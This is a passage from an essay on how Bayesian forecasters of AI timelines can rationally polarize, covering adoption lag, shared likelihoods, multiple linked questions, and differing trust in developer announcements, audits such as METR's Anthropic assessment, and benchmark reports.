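| Long, lag | 0.24 | 0.072 | 0.16 | 0.048 |
| Short, prompt | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Long, prompt | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.64 | 0.320 |
| Total | 1 | 0.452 | 1 | 0.408 |

A's new probability for short timelines is (0.336 + 0.014) / 0.452, or 0.77. B's is (0.024 + 0.016) / 0.408, or 0.10. They have polarized, and the gap has grown from 50 percentage points to about 68.

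Their beliefs about lag also move apart. A's rises from 0.80 to 0.90, because someone who expects powerful AI soon needs lag to explain the weak releases. B's falls from 0.20 to 0.18. Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, finds the same tendency in larger populations whose members share a network and its evidence. If the members' beliefs spread apart overall, their answers to different questions also become correlated. His model leaves out trust, alliances and other social forces, which surely matter too. Still, if people with short timelines also share a view about adoption, that alone doesn't show that they are copying one another.

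Neither forecaster would have counted every possible result as support for their view. Any other result would have lowered A's estimate to 64% and raised B's to 27%, bringing them much closer together.

If the bottom-right number in the table were 0.15 instead of 0.5, both forecasters would become more confident of short timelines. B's response therefore depends on his view that slow AI progress with prompt adoption would often produce this result, so A should ask him to defend that view.

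### Whether this counts the evidence twice

A can look as though she is cheating, because she blames the weak releases on lag on the strength of her belief in short timelines, and then treats the result as support for that belief. Lord, Ross and Lepper made this charge against the students in their study. They saw nothing wrong with trusting a study less because its conclusion seemed implausible. They objected only to biased assimilation, which is then using the study, judged in this way, to strengthen the original belief.

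Jern and colleagues reply that a correct Bayesian update can do both. In the table above, A multiplies the probability of each combination just once, by the probability of the result under that combination. Her new probabilities for lag and for short timelines are two sums from the same column. She doesn't work out one and then use it to calculate the other, even if it sounds that way when she explains her reasoning.

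A would be double counting if she used the result to raise her probability of lag from 0.8 to 0.90, and then used 0.90 instead of 0.8 to interpret the same result. She would end at 80% for short timelines, when the correct answer is 77%. Suppose instead that, after seeing the result, she treats lag as certain. Her likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.3, or 2, and she ends at 82%. If B becomes equally certain that adoption is prompt, he ends at 5% instead of the correct 10%. Jern and colleagues accept that the charge of double counting is fair against people who make such errors, for instance by throwing out a study entirely once they judge it to be probably wrong.

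The error can become large over many results. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) describes people who receive both clear and unclear signals about a hypothesis. The unclear ones are equally common whether or not the hypothesis is true, so a Bayesian ignores them. But these people read each unclear signal as support for whatever they currently think more likely, and remember it as if it had been clear. In one example, two of them start out 75% and 25% confident in the hypothesis. After three clear signals for it, two against and five unclear, they are at over 99% and 2%. Two Bayesians with the same starting beliefs and signals would both have risen, to 86% and 40%.

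People do make such mistakes. In *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018) told 255 people about two countries that had each tested six missiles. One country had one success and the other had four. Another missile then exploded successfully on the border, and nobody knew whose it was. The right response was to raise the estimate of both countries' skill by the same amount. Of the participants who were asked nothing further about the explosion, about 14% did so. Another 12.5% raised both estimates but raised the more successful country's by more, as double counting would predict, and 35% gave that country all the credit. Yet when other participants estimated whose missile it was, almost none were certain. People seem able to judge a probability sensibly and then ignore it when they update their beliefs.

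So the reply is a sound defense of A and B, who did the arithmetic in one step, but not of every real forecaster who says the same things.

### Learning about one question while another stays open

A and B disagreed about timelines from the start, but two people with identical forecasts can also diverge. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Two onlookers get different private hints about the first player's coin, but neither can say who is likely to win. Then both get the same hint about the second player's coin, and they favour different players.

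They turned this into an experiment with 48 students, who bet on which of two groups an urn belonged to. The answer depended on whether two features of the urn matched. Each student saw one private draw, which indicated the first feature correctly three times in four, and then 14 public draws. The private draw alone should have left everyone at 50% for each group. But once public draws had settled the second feature, a Bayesian who had seen one colour in private should put 75% on a given group, and one who had seen the other colour should put 25% on that same group.

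Disagreement between students grew when the public draws concerned only the second feature and shrank when they covered both, much as the theory predicted. However, about a fifth of the students took sides after the private draw, when they had no reason to. At the end, everyone also saw how the whole group had bet, which should have been enough to restore agreement, but a sizeable minority still held opposing views. On average, the students gave their own information more than twice as much weight as that of the other five people in their group.

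AI forecasting may resemble the version with one-sided public draws. Benchmark scores and mathematical proofs are public, and they are mainly about what AI can do. Much of what people believe about adoption probably comes from their own workplaces. If so, a year of impressive results could settle what AI can do and leave forecasters further apart on timelines, because each combines that shared answer with a different private belief about adoption.

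### Why whole camps would move apart

The direction in which A and B moved had nothing to do with their timelines. With the invented numbers, anyone who gives lag more than about 57% should raise their probability of short timelines, and anyone below that should lower it. Add two more forecasters, C and D, who combine the same priors differently:

| Forecaster | Short timelines before | Lag before | Short timelines after |
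|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 77% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 27% |
| D | 70% | 20% | 50% |

A and B polarize, but C and D move toward each other. If all four types were equally common, people with short timelines would not, as a group, move further from people with long ones. A third variable can therefore explain why two people polarize, but it isn't enough to explain why two groups do.

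Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, call the third variable an ancillary matter. They call a result *equivocal* if it supports the hypothesis in one state of that matter and counts against it in the other. For a whole population to polarize, the evidence has to be equivocal and people's beliefs about the ancillary matter have to correlate with their beliefs about the hypothesis. Benoît and Dubra argue that this correlation arises without bias if earlier evidence was equivocal in the same way. Many psychologists would instead attribute it to people choosing whichever view of the ancillary matter protects their opinion.

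In the coding example, suppose two people both start at 50% on short timelines, but one gives lag an 80% probability and the other gives it 20%. After a first result like that of Demirer and colleagues, they are at 60% and 30% on short timelines. The person who expects lag now thinks short timelines are more likely than the other does, only because they read the evidence differently. After a second, independent result of the same kind, they are at 70% and 27%, which is polarization in the full sense.

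Unlike theories of bias, this account predicts that unfamiliar evidence whose meaning depends on a separate question should move some people one way and some the other, regardless of their previous opinions. It also suggests that specialists who have all read the same papers are especially prone to polarize. Economists who study business cycles agree that in a recession wages move little while employment moves a lot. One school takes this as proof that markets work badly and another considers it normal, so another recession of the same kind can confirm both views.

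The experimental support is suggestive at best, as Benoît and Dubra themselves say. Miller and colleagues' participants did not report polarizing over affirmative action, and the researchers wondered whether this was because the arguments were less familiar than those about the death penalty. That explanation would fit Benoît and Dubra's account, but it concerns only the change participants reported.

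Their practical advice is to stop sending people more evidence on the main question and help them agree on the ancillary matter first. Suppose A and B, now at 77% and 10%, learn for certain that adoption lags. A rises to 82% and B to 33%, which is higher than he was before the coding result. If they instead learn for certain that adoption is prompt, A falls to 32% and B to 5%. Either way, the distance between them in log-odds returns to exactly what it was before the coding result, so settling the question of lag removes only the disagreement that result added.

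### Whether people reason this way

These models show that polarization *can* be rational, but they don't show that people who polarize have reasoned like Alice or Forecaster A. Jern and colleagues built their networks long after the experiments, and don't claim that the Stanford students had any particular belief about experts.

Scott Plous came closer to checking this in an experiment on nuclear deterrence that Benoît and Dubra discuss. He had people read about a false alarm that briefly put American forces on higher alert, and asked whether it mattered more that the system had failed or that the safeguards had worked. People who chose the safeguards became more confident that deterrence is safe, and those who chose the failure became less confident, as the theory requires. But someone who already believed deterrence was safe might have chosen the safeguards for that reason, so the experiment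 can't rule out bias.

The disease experiment by Jern and colleagues avoids the problem by giving its 417 online participants their priors. Gelpí and colleagues later repeated the task. The conflicting test results should have made participants surer of their first diagnosis in one condition and changed nothing in a control condition.

When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of people in the first condition became surer, compared with 22% in the control condition. Without that question, people in the first condition were still more likely to become surer than those in the control condition, but their most common response, at 40%, was to become less sure. So people's priors influenced how they read the tests in the direction the model predicts, but with or without the question, more than half of those who should have become surer did not.

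## What is ruled out when forecasters agree on what the evidence means

The two forecasters in the coding example polarized because they disagreed about how long firms take to adopt AI. Suppose no such third variable divides them, and they agree on how probable a result is under every answer to the question itself. If the question is whether transformative AI will arrive by 2030, they now share a likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction. A yes-or-no question like this involves only two likelihoods, but timeline forecasts are usually about a date, and a forecaster who spreads her probability over thirty possible years has thirty. Agreeing on all thirty still rules out one strong form of polarization, but it permits more divergence than one might expect.

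### Shifting a whole distribution

One forecaster, Erin, has earlier timelines than another, Leo, in the strictest sense if her probability of arrival is at least as high as his for every deadline and higher for at least one. Economists say that Leo's distribution of dates *stochastically dominates* Erin's. Similarly, a result shifts Erin's whole distribution earlier if it raises her probability of arrival for some deadlines and lowers it for none.

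This test is demanding because someone who becomes more confident of arrival by 2030 but less confident of arrival by 2040 has shifted neither earlier nor later.

*Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) applies the test to polarization, which it defines as Erin's whole distribution shifting earlier and Leo's shifting later. The paper proves that no result can polarize two people who follow Bayes' rule and agree on how probable the result would be if each date were correct, as long as both give some probability to every date on the same finite list.

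To see why, write Bayes' rule for a single date:

$$P(\text{date} \mid E) = P(\text{date}) \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{date})}{P(E)}$$

The denominator is the forecaster's own average of the likelihoods, weighted by her prior. A date therefore gains probability if its likelihood is above her average and loses probability if it is below. Erin and Leo agree on the likelihoods but can have different averages.

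For Erin to shift earlier, the earliest date on the list can't lose probability and the latest can't gain any, so the result must be at least as probable under the earliest date as under the latest. For Leo to shift later, it must be at least as probable under the latest as under the earliest. Both can be true only if the result is equally probable under the two dates, and that probability equals both forecasters' averages. Neither forecaster then changes the probability of either date. The second-earliest date also can't lose probability for Erin or gain any for Leo, and since their averages are equal, the result's probability under that date must match the average too. The same reasoning applies to each remaining date in turn, so the result is equally probable under every date and neither forecaster moves.

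The restriction to a finite list matters little in practice, since a forecaster can list the years of this century and add "later or never". Danenberg (2026) says in *Bayesian Polarization* that the question is still open for a continuous range of dates. Baliga and colleagues intended the theorem mainly as a benchmark. They also show that people who dislike unknown probabilities can polarize despite sharing likelihoods, but such people don't update by Bayes' rule.

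### Medians can still move apart

In a simplified example, transformative AI arrives in one of three periods: soon (2027 to 2036), middle (2037 to 2046) or late (2047 to 2056). Erin and Leo then learn something that is five times as likely if it arrives soon or late as if it arrives in the middle period. This might be a strong sign that current methods will either succeed quickly or stall.

| | Erin before | Erin after | Leo before | Leo after |
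|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | 50% | 66% | 20% | 26% |
| Middle | 30% | 8% | 30% | 8% |
| Late | 20% | 26% | 50% | 66% |

If both forecasters spread their probability evenly within each period, Erin's average date moves about a year earlier and Leo's about a year later, so the gap between their averages grows from 6 years to almost 8. Erin's median moves from the end of 2036 to 2034 and Leo's from the start of 2047 to 2049, so the gap between their medians grows more, from 10 years to nearly 15. A newspaper that reported only the medians could fairly write that the same evidence had moved the two camps further apart.

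Yet Erin has also raised her probability for Leo's favourite period, from 20% to 26%, and Leo has done the same for hers. Both have moved probability from the middle period to the periods on either side, so both are now more confident of arrival by the end of 2036 and less confident of arrival by the end of 2046. The medians don't show this shared change, but the dates by which each forecaster is 90% confident of arrival would. Erin's 90% date moves about a year later, while her median moves more than two years earlier.

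Economists have made this mistake too. In *Political Polarization*, Dixit and Weibull (2006) tried to explain why a failing policy makes some citizens call for its reversal and others for more of it. They gave examples in which Bayesians seem to polarize, but Baliga and colleagues point out that only the means or medians in those examples move apart, not the whole distributions.

Looking at a single deadline can also mislead. Suppose Erin starts at 50%, 40% and 10% for the three periods and Leo at 30%, 10% and 60%. They then see a result that has a 30% probability if AI comes soon, 10% if it comes in the middle period and 50% if it comes late. Erin's probability of arrival by the end of 2036 rises from 50% to 63%, and Leo's falls from 30% to 23%. They polarize on this yes-or-no question even though they agree completely on how likely the result is in each case. This happens because Erin's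 alternative to "soon" is mainly the middle period, which the result counts against, while Leo's is mainly the late period, which the result supports. The theorem guarantees only that they won't move in opposite directions at every deadline. Here, both lower their probability of arrival by the end of 2046, Erin from 90% to 79% and Leo from 40% to 25%.

### How much protection the theorem gives

The condition that both people take every date seriously matters a lot. If Erin starts at 60% for soon, 40% for middle and 0% for late, and Leo starts at 0% for soon, 40% for middle and 60% for late, the same evidence against the middle period moves Erin to 88% for soon and Leo to 88% for late. They have polarized in the full sense because neither gave the other's favoured period any probability that could grow.

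If Erin gives that period 1%, the theorem applies again, but the result is almost the same. Starting at 60%, 39% and 1%, she ends at about 87%, 11% and 1.5%. Her distribution hasn't strictly shifted earlier, because the probability of late arrival rose by half a percentage point, but in any ordinary sense she and Leo have still moved a long way apart. So the theorem is a good reason to look at whole distributions, but it gives little reason to expect that agreement about evidence will keep confident people close together.

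Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, show that if two Bayesians share likelihoods, each expects new evidence to move the other's average towards their own, and to move it further the more informative the evidence is. Before seeing the evidence, both therefore expect the gap between their averages to shrink. This requires evidence that points consistently one way, so that if it favours late arrival over middle, it doesn't also favour soon over middle. The priors must also be ordered in a similar way. Yes-or-no questions always meet both conditions.

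Suppose Nora and Tom, whose gap widened after the Riemann proof, shared both likelihoods and not just their ratio. Before the proof, Nora expected Tom to move from 10% to 11% on average, and Tom expected Nora to move from 50% to 48%. Each thought the gap would probably narrow a little, but the less likely outcome, a proof, widened it. So two forecasters who both expect next year's results to widen the gap between them on a yes-or-no question can't think they share likelihoods.

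People's expectations seem to roughly follow this pattern. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026), participants predicted how evidence would change another person's beliefs about factual statements, some of them politically charged. Participants expected evidence to bring the other person closer to their own view, but they expected an accurate source to do this only slightly better than a poor one.

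### Several questions at once

Arguments about AI are usually about more than a date. Suppose Erin and Leo are now considering two questions: whether AI that can do nearly all computer work will arrive soon or late, and whether AI's effect on economic growth over the next fifteen years will be large or small. The first question is about ability because an economic milestone would partly answer the second. Neither question is background for the other, and Erin and Leo agree on how probable any evidence is under each of the four combinations of answers.

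They then learn that the answers go together. Either AI arrives soon and the effect is large, or it arrives late and the effect is small, and the evidence doesn't favour one of these over the other. The numbers come from an example by Danenberg about economic and immigration policy:

| | Erin before | Erin after | Leo before | Leo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and large | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
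| Soon and small | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Late and large | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Late and small | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| **Soon, in total** | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| **Large, in total** | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Erin becomes more confident of early arrival and of a large effect, and Leo becomes less confident of both. The two mixed combinations had pulled both forecasters towards 50% on each question, because half of the probability on those combinations counted towards early arrival and half towards late. Once they are ruled out, Erin favours early arrival with a large effect by three to one, and Leo favours the opposite combination by the same odds.

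If they had instead learned that the answers go in opposite directions, both would have ended at 50% on both questions and agreed. Danenberg proves that with two yes-or-no questions, learning that the answers go in the same direction is the only kind of evidence that can keep two people polarized on both, however much more of it they see. Larger problems allow other kinds, but the evidence must still leave the extreme answers to each question open, and it can't decisively favour the high answers or the low ones overall. It also can't show that high answers to one question always come with low answers to the other.

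Danenberg suggests this may help explain American politics, where politicians' positions on separate issues have become more extreme and more closely linked. Learning that issues belong together might have caused some of the divergence, though people usually treat the two trends as simply occurring together. The model shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show that voters or politicians actually learned this.

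People should also expect only a limited amount of this polarization. Erin and Leo each thought there was a 50% chance that the answers went together, and when they learned that the answers did, the gap between them on each question grew by 25 percentage points. In Danenberg's version with adjustable numbers, if both had thought the chance was 90%, the gap would have grown by only 5 points. It grows less because people who already assume that the questions are linked have mostly moved apart before they learn that the answers go together.

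For AI, the evidence would have to rule out both mixed cases, early arrival with a small economic effect and late arrival with a large one. It would have to show that firms quickly turn a new ability into output, which excludes the first case, and that weaker AI does little for growth, which excludes the second. The study of software developers suggests that new abilities don't turn into output quickly, since developers' releases rose far less than their code. So far there is little sign that forecasters are learning that ability and economic impact go together, though a few years of rapid adoption could change that.

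### The stronger forms that stay impossible

In the table above, Erin and Leo move apart on each question separately, but not on the combinations. Both double their probability for "soon and large", Erin from 3/8 to 3/4 and Leo from 1/8 to 1/4. A government that needs to prepare only for that case would find both advisers more worried than before.

Danenberg therefore asks how far the polarization can extend. For two yes-or-no questions, the answers are:

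| Erin rises and Leo falls on | After one result | After endless results of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Soon" and "large", taken separately | Possible | Possible |
| Those two, and "soon and large" | Possible | Impossible |
| All of those, and "at least one of soon and large" | Impossible | Impossible |

The middle row needs evidence that favours one side. Suppose a result is certain if AI is late and its effect small, has a 50% chance if AI is soon and its effect large, and is impossible in the mixed cases. Erin starts at 70% for "soon and large", 2% for "late and small" and 14% for each mixed case, and Leo starts with the 70% and 2% swapped. After the result, Erin's probability for "soon and large" rises to 95% and Leo's falls from 2% to 1.4%. But both raise "late and small", Erin from 2% to 5% and Leo from 70% to 99%. More results like this would eventually bring whichever of them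 was wrong over to the other's side.

The bottom row extends the theorem of Baliga and colleagues to several questions, for much the same reason. To move apart on "at least one of soon and large", Leo would have to raise his probability of "late and small" while Erin lowered hers. Suppose Erin also raised her probability of "soon and large" while Leo lowered his. The result would then have to be more probable than Erin's average and less probable than Leo's under "soon and large", and the reverse under "late and small". Erin's average would have to be both lower and higher than Leo's, which is impossible.

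## Different degrees of trust in what AI developers report

Erin and Leo could agree on every likelihood because neither of them doubted the evidence. AI forecasters often have reason to doubt theirs, because much of what the public knows about the most advanced systems comes from the companies that sell them. When a developer announces a breakthrough, readers see only the announcement, so what they should learn from it depends on how much they trust the developer. Trust is therefore a third variable, like the adoption lag in the coding example, and people can disagree about it even if they agree about everything else.

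### One announcement, two updates

Suppose a reliable developer announces a breakthrough with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.1 if it isn't. An unreliable developer announces one with probability 0.8 either way, because it wants the attention. Let t be a reader's *trust*, meaning the probability she gives to the developer being reliable. Her likelihood ratio for the breakthrough averages over the two kinds of developer:

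$$\frac{0.9\,t + 0.8\,(1-t)}{0.1\,t + 0.8\,(1-t)}$$

Mina has a trust of 0.9, so her ratio is 0.89/0.17, or about 5.2. Karl has a trust of 0.2, so his is 0.82/0.66, or about 1.2. Before the announcement both give the breakthrough a 50% chance, and both treat the developer's reliability as a separate question. The update (with invented numbers, as before) looks like this:

| Combination | Chance of announcement | Mina's prior | Mina's product | Karl's prior | Karl's product |
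|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, real | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Reliable, not real | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Unreliable, real | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Unreliable, not real | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.74 |

Mina's probability for the breakthrough rises to 84% and Karl's to 55%. They started with the same probability, and one announcement has moved them 29 percentage points apart.

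The same columns show that trust in the developer falls from 90% to 85% for Mina and from 20% to 14% for Karl, because an unreliable developer was more likely to make this announcement (80%) than a reliable one (50%). Someone more than 87.5% sure of the breakthrough beforehand would have gained trust instead. So an announcement can move two people further apart on whether to trust the developer, even when it can't do so on the claim itself.

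In this model they can't, because the numerator exceeds the denominator by 0.8t. Trusting the developer less makes the update smaller, but it never brings the ratio below 1.

Distrust also makes forecasters update less when a developer announces nothing. If the developer had made no announcement, Mina would have dropped to 12% and Karl only to 35%, leaving Karl the more optimistic of the two. People with long timelines often distrust AI companies, but distrust alone doesn't justify long timelines.

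### When an announcement counts against the claim

For the announcement to lower Karl's probability, he has to believe something more specific. Suppose he thinks an unreliable developer announces breakthroughs more often when progress stalls, with probability 0.9 if there is no breakthrough and 0.5 if there is one. His ratio is then 0.58/0.74, or about 0.8, and the announcement lowers his probability from 50% to 44%. Mina accepts the same numbers, but her probability still rises to 83% because she thinks the developer is probably reliable. With these numbers, anyone who gives the developer less than a one-third chance of being reliable will think a breakthrough less likely after the announcement.

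This belief is plausible, since a company with a real breakthrough may want to hide it from competitors, and a company without one may need to reassure its investors. But it requires Karl to treat silence as a sign of progress, which would raise his probability to 62%. Someone who took both hype and silence as evidence of a stall would violate the martingale property.

There is some evidence that people reason like this about scientists. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) cites a 2016 experiment by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky with 325 American and 400 Australian participants, some of whom read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Those who read this put the level of agreement at 91% on average, compared with 57% among those who didn't. In Australia, the message raised acceptance of human-caused warming most among strong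 supporters of free markets. But in the United States, strong supporters of free markets who read it accepted human-caused warming less, and trusted climate scientists less, than similar people who hadn't read it.

Cook and Lewandowsky then fitted a Bayesian network to the answers. For an American who distrusts climate scientists, the fitted chance of a scientific consensus is 84% if human-caused warming is false and 4% if it is true. For a distrustful Australian, the figures are 48% and 94%. The message therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 for the American and about 2 for the Australian. The American pattern is an extreme version of Karl's second set of numbers. Cook and Lewandowsky think such people expect scientists to manufacture a consensus.

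I would not rely on the 4% figure. It is probably based on very few people, since hardly anyone distrusts climate scientists but accepts what they say about warming.

The comparison is also between groups, so the study did not directly measure anyone's change of mind. The difference between the two countries in acceptance of warming narrowly missed statistical significance. The network itself is fully Bayesian, but Cook and Lewandowsky leave open whether it is rational to expect a fabricated consensus.

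Reports often contain a number instead of a yes or no, and then people can polarize without any theory about stalled companies. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, describes Bayesians who see a long series of figures, each made up of the true value, a constant bias of unknown size, and random noise. The noise averages out but the bias doesn't. In the long run, each person's estimate of the true value is:

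$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \alpha \times (\text{average figure} - \text{expected figure})$$

Here α is the share of any surprise that the person attributes to the true value rather than to the bias. Suppose a company keeps publishing figures for how much AI speeds up its research, and they average 2.0 times. Mina expected a true speed-up of 1.5 and no exaggeration. Karl expected a true speed-up of 1.2 and an exaggeration of 1.0, so he expected to see 2.2. If α is one half for both, Mina raises her estimate of the true speed-up to 1.75 and Karl lowers his to 1.1. Both think that higher figures are a sign of faster research, but Karl lowers his estimate because the figures were below what he expected the company to report.

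Suen also allows α to be negative, and calls people with a negative α "defiant" learners. People are defiant only if they are less sure of the bias than of the true value and strongly believe that exaggeration grows as real progress shrinks. In one of Suen's simulations, α is about −0.15, so a figure one point higher than expected lowers the estimate by about 0.15 points. This is a continuous version of Karl's theory about stalled companies.

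### Trusting the people who agree

Forecasters usually hear from several conflicting sources. Suppose the developer announces a breakthrough and an outside critic denies it. Mina trusts the developer at 0.9 and the critic at 0.2, while Karl reverses these values. Assume the critic's denials work like the developer's announcements: a reliable critic denies a false claim with probability 0.9 and a true one with probability 0.1, while an unreliable critic denies either with probability 0.8. Mina's combined likelihood ratio is then 5.2/1.2, or about 4.2, and Karl's is about 0.24. If Mina starts at 60% and Karl at 40%, Mina rises to 86% and Karl falls to 14%.

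Neither forecaster needs an unusual theory about anyone's motives. But if trust were independent of prior opinion, a randomly chosen pair of forecasters would polarize at most a quarter of the time. As with adoption lag, whole camps move apart only if trust and timelines are correlated.

O'Connor and Weatherall show how such a link can sustain itself. In their model, scientists choose between an established treatment that works half the time and a new one that is in fact better. They all share their results, but each scientist discounts a colleague's results in proportion to how far apart their beliefs are. In one example, a scientist who is 60% confident in the new treatment tests it and gets good results. Her confidence rises to 88%, while a colleague who started at 30% rises only to 45%. The gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so he will discount her next result more heavily.

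Across all the settings tried, taken together, half of the simulated groups split permanently when scientists ignored anyone whose beliefs were too far from their own. Another 40% agreed on the better treatment and 10% on the worse one. When scientists ignored no one, every group reached agreement. O'Connor and Weatherall warn that the exact percentages depend on the settings, but groups still split when the settings change.

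This model is not Bayesian in the ordinary sense. Its scientists use Jeffrey's rule, which extends Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence, and a fixed formula sets how much they trust each other based on how far apart their beliefs currently are. O'Connor and Weatherall argue that trusting people less when they disagree is justifiable, since someone who trusts her own judgement has reason to think that those people have made mistakes, but they don't claim it is rational for the individual. They also note that one can construct Bayesian beliefs that would reproduce the formula. A forecaster would still need a reason to hold those beliefs besides the fact that they reproduce it.

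In a sequel, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) let trust depend on agreement across several unrelated questions, and the scientists' answers to those questions became correlated. Something similar could happen in AI if people who disagree with a company about regulation also start to discount its benchmark scores.

### From company figures to a machine-checked proof

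Readers have to take some real AI results on trust more than others, and a company's reports about its own staff most of all. In a LessWrong discussion on the page of the user wunan, readers considered a developer's statement that heavy users of its AI reported a median productivity gain of two times and a mean of over three. One reader didn't believe it because METR had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. That is a better reason for distrust than disagreement about timelines, because it concerns how the number was produced and would apply equally to a number the reader liked.

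Even benchmark scores, which look more objective, require some trust because a developer can choose what to submit. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a very high score on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. The public version later ranked far lower. The votes were real, but readers had to trust that the model with the score was the one they could download. Readers who had doubted this from the start had less to correct in their view of the model.

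METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic lets readers rely on an auditor for much of what they would otherwise have to trust the developer to report. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

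METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Readers therefore can't check most of METR's reasoning. But METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material and could share its highest-level conclusions freely, so the redactions give little reason to suspect that Anthropic dictated the result.

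Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. A sceptic could trust METR's honesty completely and still suspect that he would have read the same documents differently because his background assumptions differ. He can't check this without seeing the documents, so he has to update less, in either direction, than the full evidence might have justified.

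The case also gives reason to doubt that developers always exaggerate. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Developers have a reason to overstate their progress to attract customers, but they also have a reason to understate it if their safety policies impose duties above a certain speed. In Suen's terms, readers may disagree about the sign of the bias as well as its size.

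Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment moved many people toward shorter timelines. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He also says the doubling matched what had obviously been happening, and someone who already believed that had little left to learn from METR. A reader who distrusts everyone involved should barely move either. To move toward *longer* timelines, a reader would need a reason to think METR was more likely to report a doubling if progress was slow than if it was fast, and it is hard to see what that reason would be.

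The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own cyber tests, so it doesn't have to rely on developers' reports of the results. Readers still have to trust the way the tests were set up. A model that breaks into a simulated company network can look more capable than it is if nobody is defending the network, or if a mistake in the set-up gives the model extra access. Disclosing such a mistake gives readers a reason to trust the tester, since a tester who wanted a dramatic headline might leave it out. Most of the remaining disagreement is then about how well the simulated network represents a real one.

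Trust in the developer hardly matters for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because anyone with enough computing power can run the checks. The developer's commercial interest does not affect whether the proof is valid. Häggström and Marcus could therefore disagree sharply about the proof's implications without disagreeing about whether it was correct.

But the Lean files establish only that the theorem is true. They don't show how much Alpöge steered the work, or how many other famous problems the same system failed to solve. The public depends on what he and Anthropic choose to disclose about both. Marcus's argument rests partly on the months of human guidance, so even here, different degrees of trust in those disclosures could explain a little of the dispute about implications.

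### What audits and track records can repair

If distrust causes part of a disagreement, a good record should reduce it. How quickly this happens depends on what goes into the record. Return to the first set of numbers, and suppose outsiders later establish for certain whether the breakthrough was real:

| What happened | Mina's trust, from 90% | Karl's trust, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The developer announced a real breakthrough | 91% | 22% |
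| It announced one that wasn't real | 53% | 3% |
| It announced nothing, and there was nothing | 98% | 53% |
| It announced nothing, but had a real breakthrough | 82% | 11% |

Confirmed announcements barely raise Karl's trust in the developer, because he expects even an unreliable developer to make frequent announcements, some of them true. It would take twelve confirmed announcements in a row to raise his trust from 20% to 50%. A single confirmed case in which the developer had no result to announce and made no announcement would raise his trust more. A company that wants sceptics to believe its successes should therefore commit in advance to publishing certain results, whatever they turn out to be, and let outsiders verify the disappointing ones.

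The same logic applies to auditors. METR's record suggests that it does not go easy on AI companies, even though it depends on them for access and acknowledges that they give it free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey. In November, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Suppose an independent auditor would publish criticism like this in 60% of its reviews and a compliant one in 10%. A reader who was initially 50% confident that METR is independent would be 97% confident after two such reviews.

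Karl might reply that METR's two criticisms both suggested Anthropic had been too relaxed about accelerating research. That is good evidence that METR doesn't flatter Anthropic, but no evidence that METR would notice if acceleration were slower than everyone thought. To win over people with long timelines, an auditor needs to have published some findings that progress was less impressive than a developer claimed. It would also help if both camps agreed on an auditor, and on what each possible finding would mean, before anyone knew the result.

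Two forecasters who trust an audit equally get the same likelihood ratio for the claim it examines, but they may disagree about what the claim means for timelines. METR's main measure shows Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Forecasters who trust every number in the assessment can still choose different explanations and so expect different things from next year's models.

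## Auxiliary hypotheses that can absorb any AI result

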